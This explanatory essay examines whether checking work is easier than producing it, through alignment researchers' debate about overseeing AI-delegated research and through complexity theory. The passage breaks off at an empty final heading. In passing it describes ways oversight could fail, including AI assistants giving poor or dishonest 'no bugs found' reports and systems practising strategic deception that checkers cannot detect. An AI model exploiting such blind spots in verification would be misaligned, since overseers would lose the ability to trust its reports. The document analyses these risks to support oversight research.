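# Is checking a solution easier than producing one? The dispute over open-ended tasks

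## What the claim says and who disputes it

"Verification is easier than generation" is a principle that researchers took from computer science and now use in arguments about artificial intelligence. In its simplest form, it means that a person can often recognise a good solution without being able to find one, and with much less effort. People who hope to hand scientific research to AI systems rely on this principle because, if checking is easier, humans can keep control of work that a more capable machine has done. Their critics reply that the principle fits puzzles far better than it fits research, strategy or design.

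Sudoku is a clear example of a task where checking a solution is easier than producing one. The solver has to fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and a hard grid can take an hour. Checking a finished grid means looking over 27 groups of nine digits, which takes a minute or two and little skill. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, also gives a case where checking is harder. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence (his example is to eat only bison and broccoli), but finding out whether it benefits a general population takes years. Researchers would have to recruit a large group, keep them on the diet, and wait for their health to diverge from that of people who ate normally.

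Many tasks lie between these extremes. The usual way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again. Following a stranger's data-processing script can take as long as writing a new one, and Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

*Generation* means producing a candidate solution to a task. *Verification*, or checking, means deciding whether a candidate is good enough to accept. A *specification* is an explicit statement of the requirements a solution must meet. The rules of sudoku are a complete specification, so the checker needs only the rules and the grid. The claim "this diet improves health" is much less exact until somebody decides which illnesses count, over how many years, and for whom.

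A *certificate* is extra information that comes with an answer and makes the answer quick to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) explains that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. If the question is whether such a product has a divisor, other than 1, below some limit, a bare "yes" is hard to check. If the "yes" comes with the divisor as a certificate, one division confirms it.

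The dispute is mostly about *open-ended tasks*, which are tasks such as research, design or strategy where nobody writes down a complete test of success in advance.

### The positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, set out the pessimistic case in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. It lists many reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, will prove lethal. Several of its arguments concern checking. It argues that an AGI considers options its overseers never think of, so they cannot examine all the possibilities themselves. It also argues that an AGI's outputs take effect in a world nobody fully understands, so inspecting an output does not settle whether its consequences will be good. Finally, it argues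 that any plan worth requesting will draw on facts that the AGI has worked out and people have not, so people cannot trace everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable", where a pivotal output is roughly a plan or design powerful enough to put the world out of danger.

Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky imagines showing a correct design for an air conditioner to people of the thirteenth century. They could not tell from it why the air would come out cold, because the machine exploits physical laws they have never heard of. But they could feel the cold air from a working air conditioner, which shows a limit of the argument. His case is strongest when people must accept or reject a solution before trying it, especially when a bad trial cannot be undone.

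Paul Christiano answered the same year. Christiano works on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and he helped to develop the now standard method of training language models on human ratings. He called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and wrote that in practical research and development verification is much easier than generation "in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples from different fields, he supplied these:

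| Field | What he finds easier to check than to produce | What the checker has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and machine learning | A good paper. Even a mediocre theorist can recognise an important new idea, including in areas that still lack formal definitions | In machine learning, more than the paper itself: independent replications, or the code |
| Software | A good piece of programming | The running program, clear explanations, and good tests from its author |
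| Physics | A theory such as quantum mechanics or general relativity; a claim about what the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) supports | Known phenomena and the collider's results |
| Hardware | A good graphics chip or quantum computer | Experiments on the machine. He is a little less sure about judging a design and a manufacturing process |
| Philosophy, forecasting of the future, alignment ideas | A good paper or proposal | Preferably, a convincing justification from its author |

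These judgments come from Christiano's experience. He gave no measurements, said that he had worked in only a few of these domains, and granted that other people have different intuitions about the fields in the last row. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because in every row the checker gets more than the candidate alone. Sometimes that extra material is very expensive. It is surely easier to judge whether LHC results support a claim than to design and build the LHC, but the judge is using the LHC. Whether checking a theory in particle physics counts as cheap therefore depends on whether the collider's cost is included.

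In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, proposed training AI systems to do alignment research and concentrating human effort on evaluating the results. His plan relies on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", which he lists among five reasons for optimism and supports with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can choose between smartphones they could never build, and employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it.

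Leike's best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, whose organisers sent some submissions to two separate committees. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. This is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also measures consistency rather than correctness, since two committees can miss the same mistake.

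Leike also makes an argument that does not depend on conference data. He argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would already be in trouble, because anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince the rest. This means the field badly needs evaluation to be easier than production, but it does not show that it is. In the same essay, Leike says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress.

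Leike also acknowledges exceptions. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot judge them without laboratory equipment, so the market is often full of poor products. If a reviewer won't run a program for fear that it hides something harmful, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) added that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise as AI improves. He proposed using AI assistants to help people evaluate harder tasks. A person may fail to find a subtle bug in a large program, but can confirm it quickly if an assistant points to the line and an input that makes it fail. He therefore defends the view that checking is easy with help, though he named knowing when to trust the assistant as an open problem.

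John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the optimists have the usual case backwards. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers objects in his house, including his keyboard, monitor, refrigerator and flip-flops. He predicts that close research into almost any of them would reveal flaws that he had not noticed, that make his life worse, and that would have been worth paying to fix. In the discussion below the post, he gives the example of a badly placed screen that makes people hold their heads at an awkward angle. They adjust without thinking, and hours later they cannot say why their necks hurt. Since buyers do not notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it do not know what to pay attention to. He still sees a real chance of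 successfully handing over most alignment work, but does not expect it to work in the usual case. He had already argued against the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, using an argument about programs that may never halt.

One commenter replied that the household examples do not address Christiano's claim, which is that checking is easier than making. A refrigerator with hidden faults counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the faults. Another commenter accused Wentworth of treating "some properties are hard to check" as if it meant "the important properties are hard to check". Wentworth answered that the weaker statement is enough for AI risk. If human survival depends on a system having some property that people cannot check, they cannot safely hand over the job of producing it, even if they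 can check many other properties. His candidates for such properties include whether a system is practising strategic deception and whether it will build another AI.

### Three claims in one slogan

The people in this dispute often talk past each other because the same few words can express any of three claims:

- (a) Many tasks are cheaper to check than to do.
- (b) This is also true of research, design and strategy.
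- (c) The checks that people can afford catch the errors that matter.

Sudoku and factoring support (a), which nobody in the dispute denies. Christiano's list is an argument for (b). Delegating important work safely requires (c), which does not follow from the other two because (a) and (b) compare the effort of checking work with the effort of doing it, while (c) concerns what checking fails to catch.

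Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one delegated project in five has a serious flaw, and that the check that is practical to run catches nine flaws in ten and never rejects sound work. Out of 1,000 projects, 200 have a flaw. The check stops 180 of them and accepts the other 20 along with the 800 sound projects. So 20 of the 820 accepted projects, about 2.4%, are *false passes*: bad candidates that the checker accepts. That rate would be excellent for mobile games. But if someone relies on 100 accepted projects, and a single false pass would do irreparable harm, the chance of at least one is above 90%. These figures don't depend on how much work the projects take, so there would be just as many false passes if checking were a thousand times easier than doing.

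So a person can fully accept (a) and (b) and still deny (c). One of Wei's own examples of an easy check illustrates this. He writes that a team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load but not how the site stores passwords, and a password leak may be the error that matters most to the site's owner.

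Conversely, (c) can be true of a task for which (b) is false, if the stakes justify the expense of checking. A bank that has two clerks add up the same column pays as much for the check as for the original sum, but it catches most mistakes.

Yudkowsky disputes (c) for one class of outputs, the decisive ones, but does not dispute (a). Wentworth disputes (c) much more widely and also doubts (b), because he thinks that in many fields knowing which questions to ask is most of the expertise. Christiano asserts (a) and (b), but it is less clear whether he holds (c) in any general form. Wentworth thinks Christiano takes checking to be easy in some absolute sense. A commenter disagreed, citing Christiano's approach to hiring, in which he treats judging whether someone is good at a job as a hard problem. Leike's hopes depend on (c) becoming true with the help of AI assistants, at least for long enough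 to get useful alignment research done.

### What depends on the answer

Quick, accurate checking makes an unreliable system useful, which is why Cook raises the subject in connection with generative AI. If a system gives a correct answer one time in ten and each check takes a second, the user needs ten attempts on average and spends about ten seconds checking. If each check takes a day, the system is close to useless. If the check is quick but lets bad answers through, the user ends up with wrong answers and wrongly believes they have been properly tested.

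Checking also shapes what AI systems learn to do. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He says the most trainable tasks have answers that everyone agrees on and checks that are fast, can run in bulk, closely track the quality of a solution, and rank good solutions above adequate ones. As evidence, he cites AI benchmarks, most of which are easy to check and have been solved. But he says a benchmark without most of these features would be unlikely to become popular, so existing benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks and cannot show how well AI does on them.

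AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. It generates many candidates, measures them and keeps improving on the best, which is safe when a program can measure every candidate exactly. Developers can run the same loop on AI itself by proposing a change to a model or its training, scoring the result and keeping the winner. But model quality can't be measured as exactly as the size of a hexagon, and when a bad change scores well, the loop keeps it and builds the next round on it.

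## Checking against a fixed criterion: P, NP and the classes beyond

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they need, makes the sudoku observation exact by considering ever larger puzzles. One 9 × 9 grid takes a fixed amount of work, but people can also play sudoku on 16 × 16 grids, 25 × 25 grids and so on. Theorists can then ask how fast the work of solving and the work of checking grow with the grid.

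### P, NP and the certificate

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can answer in *polynomial time*, meaning that even on the worst inputs its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. An algorithm that takes n³ steps on an input of length n runs in polynomial time, but one that takes 2^n steps does not.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that are quick to check. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a checking program V that meet these conditions for every input x:

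- V takes x and a proposed certificate c, and finishes in time polynomial in the length of x.
- If the right answer for x is yes, at least one certificate no longer than p(length of x) makes V accept.
- If the right answer is no, V rejects every certificate.

The last condition is the strictest form of *soundness*, which means V never accepts a false "yes", however clever or dishonest the person supplying the certificate. So for a problem in NP, checking is both fast and reliable. But someone has to write V before the first candidate arrives, and open-ended tasks lack such a complete test.

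The definition places no limit on how hard it is to find a certificate. Some problems in NP are easy to solve, since every problem in P is in NP. For a problem in P, V can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself.

The standard example of an NP problem that looks hard is *3-SAT*. The input is a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₅ is false, or x₉ is true". The question is whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause. A satisfying assignment is the certificate.

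Checking an assignment for a formula with 100 variables and 420 clauses takes at most three look-ups per clause, or 1,260 in total. Trying all 2^100 assignments, about 1.3 × 10^30, would take roughly 40 trillion years at a billion a second.

That comparison exaggerates the work of finding a solution, because a solver doesn't have to try every assignment. It can set a few variables, find that some clause has already failed, and discard every assignment that shares those values. Modern programs refine this idea and usually solve a formula this small in well under a second. The difficulty lies in the worst cases as formulas grow. For those, the best proven methods before 2026 took about 1.31^n steps for n variables, so every extra 100 variables multiplied the work by several hundred billion.

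3-SAT is only the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution, but a fast way to decide this would also give a fast way to find one. A solver first tests whether the whole formula has a solution. If it does, the solver sets x₁ to true and tests whether the remaining formula has a solution. If so, it keeps that value, and otherwise it sets x₁ to false. Repeating this for each variable produces a satisfying assignment, with at most 101 tests for 100 variables.

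3-SAT is also *NP-complete*. Any instance of a problem in NP can be translated in polynomial time into a 3-SAT formula that has a solution exactly when the original answer is yes. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

### What is proven and what is conjecture

By definition, every problem in NP has a fast and sound way to check a certificate. The claim that finding a certificate can take far more computation than checking one is a conjecture, written P ≠ NP. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. They also quote the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who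 wrote in late November that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

Aaronson wrote this two days after Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Mathematicians have fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

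Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers have regarded Valiant's conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, up to a constant in the exponent, and OpenAI's gives 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds outgrow every polynomial, but they fall far short of the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method uses.

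Even if the proofs stand, P versus NP remains open. The permanent adds up a product for every possible arrangement, but finding one satisfying assignment doesn't require a sum over all of them. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's own paper as claiming only the algebraic result.

If P = NP, people who delegate work would lose nothing as checkers, because V would be just as fast and just as sound. Answers might take less computation to produce, but Basu and Sabin point out that a proof of P = NP need not provide an algorithm fast enough to use. For example, an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice.

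### How large the gap is: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would imply that 3-SAT needs more than polynomial time, but not how much more. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, even with an extra polynomial factor. The exponent must therefore grow in proportion to the number of variables. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply ETH. Hundreds of papers have assumed ETH to argue that the known algorithms for other problems are close to the best possible.

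OpenAI published an algorithm that contradicts ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own later that month. Both companies credit their AI models with the result. The algorithms do more than decide whether a formula has a solution, since they count all its satisfying assignments. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

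2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

where O hides a constant. The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, and ETH fails. The factor shrinks extremely slowly. With the hidden constant left out and logarithms taken to base 2, it is about 0.66 for 2^100 variables, 0.13 for 2^10,000 and 0.02 for 2^1,000,000. Polynomial time would require the whole exponent to stay below a fixed multiple of log n, so the algorithms are nowhere near it.

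The hidden constants push any benefit out to sizes with no physical meaning. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated where the new algorithms begin to beat the best older ones, and tightened parts of Anthropic's construction to bring that point down:

| Algorithm | Task | Size at which the gain begins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, before the changes | Counting solutions, as many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
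| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | Counting solutions, as many clauses as variables | about 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's, before the changes | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |
| OpenAI's main algorithm | Any 3-SAT formula | at least 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables |

The smallest entry, 2^420, is about 10^126, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Written out, 2^(8.6 × 10^9) has about 2.6 billion digits. These estimates come from a single-author preprint that Majdoddin wrote with Anthropic's models. He computes them from the main term of each bound, so the true thresholds may be higher. A separate note by Tulsyan arrived at the same 2^33,858, and the OpenAI figure comes from a calculation by Stefan Szeider.

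Better constants alone would not make the method practical. Majdoddin proves that a class of algorithms, which includes Anthropic's as written, cannot gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but its constants are too large for it to help either. He adds that both companies' papers describe their algorithms as not meant to be run.

Researchers differ on how firmly to treat ETH as refuted. Brunner and colleagues call it false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes more cautiously that the algorithms refute it if the reported bounds hold. A program has checked OpenAI's formal proof, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organising a review by human experts. Eurasia Review mentions a preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, dated 25 November, with another argument against ETH. The refutation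 is therefore probably correct, although the review was still under way on 19 November.

### What can replace the hypothesis

Some researchers feared for their life's work. Daniel Lokshtanov said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which retells a WIRED report. Brunner and colleagues argue that most ETH-based results survive with slightly weaker bounds. They propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. SH states that, for any fixed ε > 0, no algorithm can decide in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps whether a formula of length L, with clauses of any length, is satisfiable. Brunner and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ruling out 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for 3-SAT with n variables.

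The new algorithms are compatible with SH because they do not reduce the power of n in the exponent. An algorithm with exponent n^0.99 would violate SH, while one with exponent n / √(log n) would not, even if the difference between them appears only when n is very large. Even a running time of 2^(√n), which SH rules out, grows much faster than any polynomial. At 10,000 variables it equals 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, the same as for the exhaustive search on the small formula above.

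One result that carries over from ETH to SH is about whether a road map drawn without crossings has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. A known translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s (variables plus clauses) into such a map with about s² junctions. An algorithm that answered the question for maps with N junctions in 2^(N^0.49) steps could therefore decide the formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which would contradict SH. The translation rules out 2^(N^c) steps for any c below 1/2 under SH, while under ETH it rules out anything substantially faster than 2^(√N) steps.

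SH is too weak for results that depend on logarithmic factors. In the *k × k Clique* problem, k² points stand in a grid, lines connect some of them, and the task is to decide whether one can choose a point from each row so that every two chosen points are connected. There are k^k possible choices. ETH implied that no algorithm improves on k^k by more than a constant factor in the exponent, whereas SH leaves open a running time of 2^k. Szeider therefore proposes assuming directly that k × k Clique is hard, since the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to speed it up in general.

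Molter starts from an older assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Under this assumption, any algorithm that finds k mutually connected points in a network of n points has a running time in which the power of n grows with k. He recovers many of the old ETH bounds from it, some in a slightly weaker form. None of the replacement assumptions has been proven, and each would imply P ≠ NP.

If the new proofs hold, the theoretical gap between finding and checking is therefore smaller than most researchers had believed, but as far as anyone knows it is still larger than any polynomial. The practical gap has not changed. No one can write down a formula on which the October algorithms would help, and checking an assignment still takes three look-ups per clause. The episode also shows how weak the support for "finding is hard" can be. Researchers had relied on ETH for 27 years because nobody had found a faster algorithm,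 which is some evidence, but its strength depends on how well people had searched. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Impagliazzo, one of ETH's originators, said he would have preferred a human to find the proof and worried that AI models could leave people mainly verifying what the machines discover.

### Claims that something does not exist

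Many of the things people want to know about a piece of work are not NP claims. You can quickly prove that a formula has a solution by showing one, but the claim that a 100-variable formula has no solution covers all 2^100 assignments, and showing that one of them fails proves almost nothing.

*Co-NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. One example is "Does this formula have no solutions?", since a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Another is "Is this program free of crashes?", as long as the question covers only inputs up to a stated length and runs up to a stated number of steps. Here, one input that makes the program crash proves that the answer is no.

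This explains a limit on the AI assistants in Leike's proposal. A bug report with a failing input is a certificate, but when the assistant reports that it found no bugs, the person has no comparable way to tell whether the program is sound or the search was poor or dishonest. The safety of delegated work often depends on reports that no problem was found.

Nobody knows whether every co-NP claim has a short certificate, that is, whether NP = co-NP. Most theorists think the two classes differ. Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm for any NP question would also answer its co-NP counterpart, and the two classes would be the same.

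Some claims of non-existence do have short proofs. To say that a number has no divisors apart from 1 and itself is to make a claim about an enormous range of possible divisors, yet Vaughan Pratt found short certificates for such claims in 1975. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test that needs no certificate. Both results use structure in the prime numbers that makes a search through the divisors unnecessary. Claims of non-existence therefore don't automatically have short certificates, but some do, depending on the subject. Nobody has found short certificates for unsatisfiable formulas in general.

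### The Swedish tour

On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a travelling salesman tour through 24,978 places in Sweden, with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the map could confirm the tour's length by checking that the route visits each place once and adding up the 24,978 distances. The claim that a tour of at most 855,597 units exists is an NP claim, and Helsgaun's route is its certificate.

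"No tour is shorter" is a co-NP claim, and proving it took another fourteen months. The researchers worked by raising a *lower bound*, a length they could prove no tour beats. Every tour uses two roads at each place, so no tour can be shorter than half the total length of the two shortest roads at each place, summed over all places. This simple bound takes one pass through the map to check, but it usually falls well below the length of the best tour, and most of the work goes into closing the gap.

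By June 2003 the Swedish team had a lower bound of 855,528, so Helsgaun's route could be shortened by at most 69 units, or less than a hundredth of one percent. On 20 May 2004 the bound reached 855,597, the length of the route, which proved that the route was optimal. According to Eurasia Review, the proof took the equivalent of about 85 years on one of the computers involved.

For most purposes the June result was already enough. A dispatcher who knows that a route is within 0.01% of the best possible has no reason to wait eleven months for the last 69 units. Lower bounds let a checker confirm that a route is close to optimal without proving that it is optimal. They work here because the map fixes the length of every route, so anyone can compute the gap between a route and the bound.

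### Claims about every reply

Plans that must succeed against an opponent raise a harder question. Suppose two players take turns setting the variables of the 100-variable formula, with the first player setting x₁, the second setting x₂, and so on. The first player wins if the finished assignment satisfies every clause. The first player can force a win if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move such that, for every further reply, and so on for 100 moves, the formula ends up true.

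Deciding such claims belongs to *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. This much memory is enough because a program can play out one line of the game at a time. It records the current values and which alternatives it has already tried, backs up one move when a line ends, and reuses the same space for the next. The program may take very long to finish, since there are up to 2^100 lines to play. The same approach, trying one certificate after another and erasing each, shows that PSPACE contains all of NP and co-NP.

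The obvious certificate for a forced win is a book that gives a winning answer to every sequence of moves the opponent could make. The opponent makes 50 of the 100 moves, so the book must cover 2^50 sequences, about 10^15. Nobody knows how to make such books short in general, and doing so for every formula would prove that NP = PSPACE, which theorists regard as very unlikely. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a checker can do much better by questioning the prover over many rounds instead of reading a document.

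The claim that a particular plan wins can be easier to refute than the claim that some winning plan exists. If a strategist writes down a short rule that fixes every response in advance, one sequence of replies that defeats the rule quickly refutes it, so "this rule wins against every reply" is a co-NP claim. Refutation becomes hard again when the strategist claims only that a good answer will be available whatever the opponent does. Real opponents can also make moves that no formula lists, so the game with variables is a favourable case for the checker.

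Little of this picture is proven. P lies inside both NP and co-NP, and both lie inside PSPACE, but nobody has ruled out that all four are the same class. The evidence that checking a plan against every reply is harder than checking a sudoku is of the same kind as the evidence that P ≠ NP. In both cases, researchers have failed for decades to find a shortcut.

### Where checking is no cheaper than solving

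Even with an exact criterion, checking a solution is sometimes provably no easier than producing one. Finding the largest of a million unordered numbers by comparing them in pairs takes 999,999 comparisons. Confirming that a given number is the largest takes just as many, because each of the other 999,999 numbers has to lose at least one comparison, and each comparison has only one loser. A number that has never lost might be the largest. Checking a claim that something is the best of its kind often requires ruling out each alternative separately, unless somebody can prove a bound that covers them all together, as on the Swedish map.

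Long calculations pose a similar problem. If a program runs for a trillion steps and reports a final state, a checker can run it again. A complete log does not help much, because it is as long as the run. Nobody knows a general way to condense the log into a document that a checker could read in far less time and accept with certainty, although checkers who tolerate a tiny chance of error have better options.

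Chess on boards of any size is one of the few natural problems that theorists have proven hard without relying on a conjecture. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position takes exponential time in the worst case. No one has found short certificates that prove who wins.

Wentworth used the halting problem to argue against the general principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program does stop, a checker can confirm this by running it and waiting. For programs that never stop, any reliable system of certificates leaves some without a valid certificate of any length. Yet a program that never stops can be written in one line, as an instruction to repeat itself forever. So even with a criterion as exact as sudoku's, no method can judge every possible answer, although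 anyone can produce a correct one in a few seconds.

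## Checking any candidate versus checking one that comes with reasons

Wentworth's halting example comes from a post of 2022 that takes less than a page. The argument in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* has four steps:

1. People who think a lot about P versus NP tend to come away believing that checking is easier than producing. Verifying a password is easier than guessing it, and verifying a solution to some equations is easier than finding one.
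2. For problems like these, that belief is essentially the conjecture that P ≠ NP.
3. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore supports only a weaker statement, that *among problems where checking is easy*, checking is easier than producing.
4. Outside that class the order can reverse. Anyone can write a program that halts (stops at some point), but no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

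Step 3 is correct, and it matters because it means complexity theory can't be cited in support of a general principle. It does not show how many of the tasks people care about are easy to check. Wentworth left the application to AI for his readers to debate in the comments.

Step 4 rests on Turing's theorem that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. So when D is given its own text, it stops if H answered that it would run forever, and runs forever if H answered that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

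The theorem shows that no single method can judge every program. It does not make any particular program unjudgeable in principle, and most programs that people write are easy to judge. The example is uneven because the producer can pick any halting program, while the checker has to handle every program. One commenter thought a fair comparison would ask the producer for *all* halting programs. Even that is possible in a sense. A computer can run every program in turns, a few steps at a time, and print each one when it stops, so every halting program eventually appears. It cannot print them in order of length, because a checker could then judge any program by waiting for a longer one to appear.

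*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) describes the same imbalance in formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Producing a valid string only requires applying the rules until none can be applied. Deciding whether the rules could have produced a given string is harder. For the grammars that describe most programming languages, a standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the string's length, and for the most powerful grammars no method always gives an answer. Peyrichou attributes this difficulty to the recogniser having to work on any string it is given.

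But Peyrichou also warns against concluding that producing is easy. People usually want a valid string with a particular meaning or form, and producing one can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. The same is true of Wentworth's example. Customers want a program to do more than halt, and writing one that also schedules a hospital's operating theatres well, for instance, is not trivial.

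### A number with two prime factors

Another commenter gave an example in which checking is hard but not impossible. A *semiprime* is a number with exactly two prime factors, such as 15 = 3 × 5. To produce a large one, choose two large primes and multiply them. Confirming that the result is a semiprime is much harder for someone who sees only the product, because nobody knows a general method substantially faster than factoring it.

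In the 1870s the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know, according to the University of Maryland's *Factoring Is Probably Not NPC*. The answer is 89,681 × 96,079, both of which are prime. Finding the smaller factor by dividing by each prime in turn would take about 8,700 divisions. A reader who already had both factors would need only one multiplication to check the product, plus 125 divisions to confirm by the same method that both are prime. A phone can now do either job instantly, but the gap between them grows with the size of the number.

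Cook used a product of two 1,000-digit primes to show that checking can be much easier than solving, and the commenter used one to show that checking can be harder. Both are right, because Cook's checker is given the factors, while the commenter's stranger has to check the number without them.

A patient enough checker would always reach the right answer in the semiprime example, unlike in the halting example. But the semiprime example is less secure, because nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method for finding the factors exists (Dawar, 2011, *Complexity Theory*). If somebody found one, as researchers did for testing primes in 2002, the stranger could quickly check whether a number is a semiprime. No such discovery could help the checker in the halting example.

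Other commenters built similar cases with cryptographic hashes, which are functions that scramble an input so that nobody can feasibly recover it. The producer picks a prime number, hashes it, and asks a stranger whether the resulting string came from a prime. In these examples the producer starts with the answer and withholds it. One reader of Wentworth's post objected to this approach in general, arguing that finding a solution to a given problem is hard for many problems in NP, while making up a problem to fit a known solution is typically trivial. The reader said the word "generation" had shifted from the first meaning to the second.

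### Sending unclear work back

Christiano based his reply on everyday experience, which he thought was the source of most people's intuition that checking is easier, rather than on complexity theory. It takes less work to review a paper than to write one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and people can tell that a piece of software is useful to them without being able to write it. He thought these examples were relevant because they come from the kinds of situations in which people want to delegate.

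He then argued that Wentworth's example was a complicated version of something mundane. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, anyone can do it by making a 12-inch pile. But if somebody delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the checker needs very precise instruments and some philosophical clarification about what "tall" means. This doesn't show that checking for a tall pile is harder than making one, because the checker can ask for a taller pile.

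The same rule works for programs. Christiano imagines asking for a program that halts and receiving one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The checker can tell the producer to try again without settling whether those axioms are consistent.

This rule makes the checker's job much easier, because the checker only has to reject every bad candidate and accept some of the good ones, rather than give the right answer for every candidate. For halting, this is easy. A program without loops or recursion always runs out of instructions and stops. A checker can also accept loops if the program fixes the number of rounds before entering them. Programs of this kind can sort a list or add up a payroll, and a checker can recognise them from their text alone. The Linux operating system applies a rule like this to small programs that users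 load into its kernel, and rejects any that its built-in checker cannot show will finish.

One commenter pointed out that websites do something similar. People can write harmless HTML, the code that makes up web pages, but it is hard to confirm that a given piece of it is harmless. Most sites therefore have visitors use a simpler formatting language instead of HTML, because harm is much easier to rule out in it.

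A checker who accepts only work she can verify will reject some good work. This matters little when clear, good candidates are plentiful, as they are for halting programs. It matters more when the best candidates are hard to understand. A factory manager who accepts only the schedules she can follow line by line may reject the one that would have saved the most money. The rule also requires the producer to make work that the checker can see is good. For some tasks, that may be far harder than producing good work, and it may occasionally be impossible.

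### Asking for the producer's reasons

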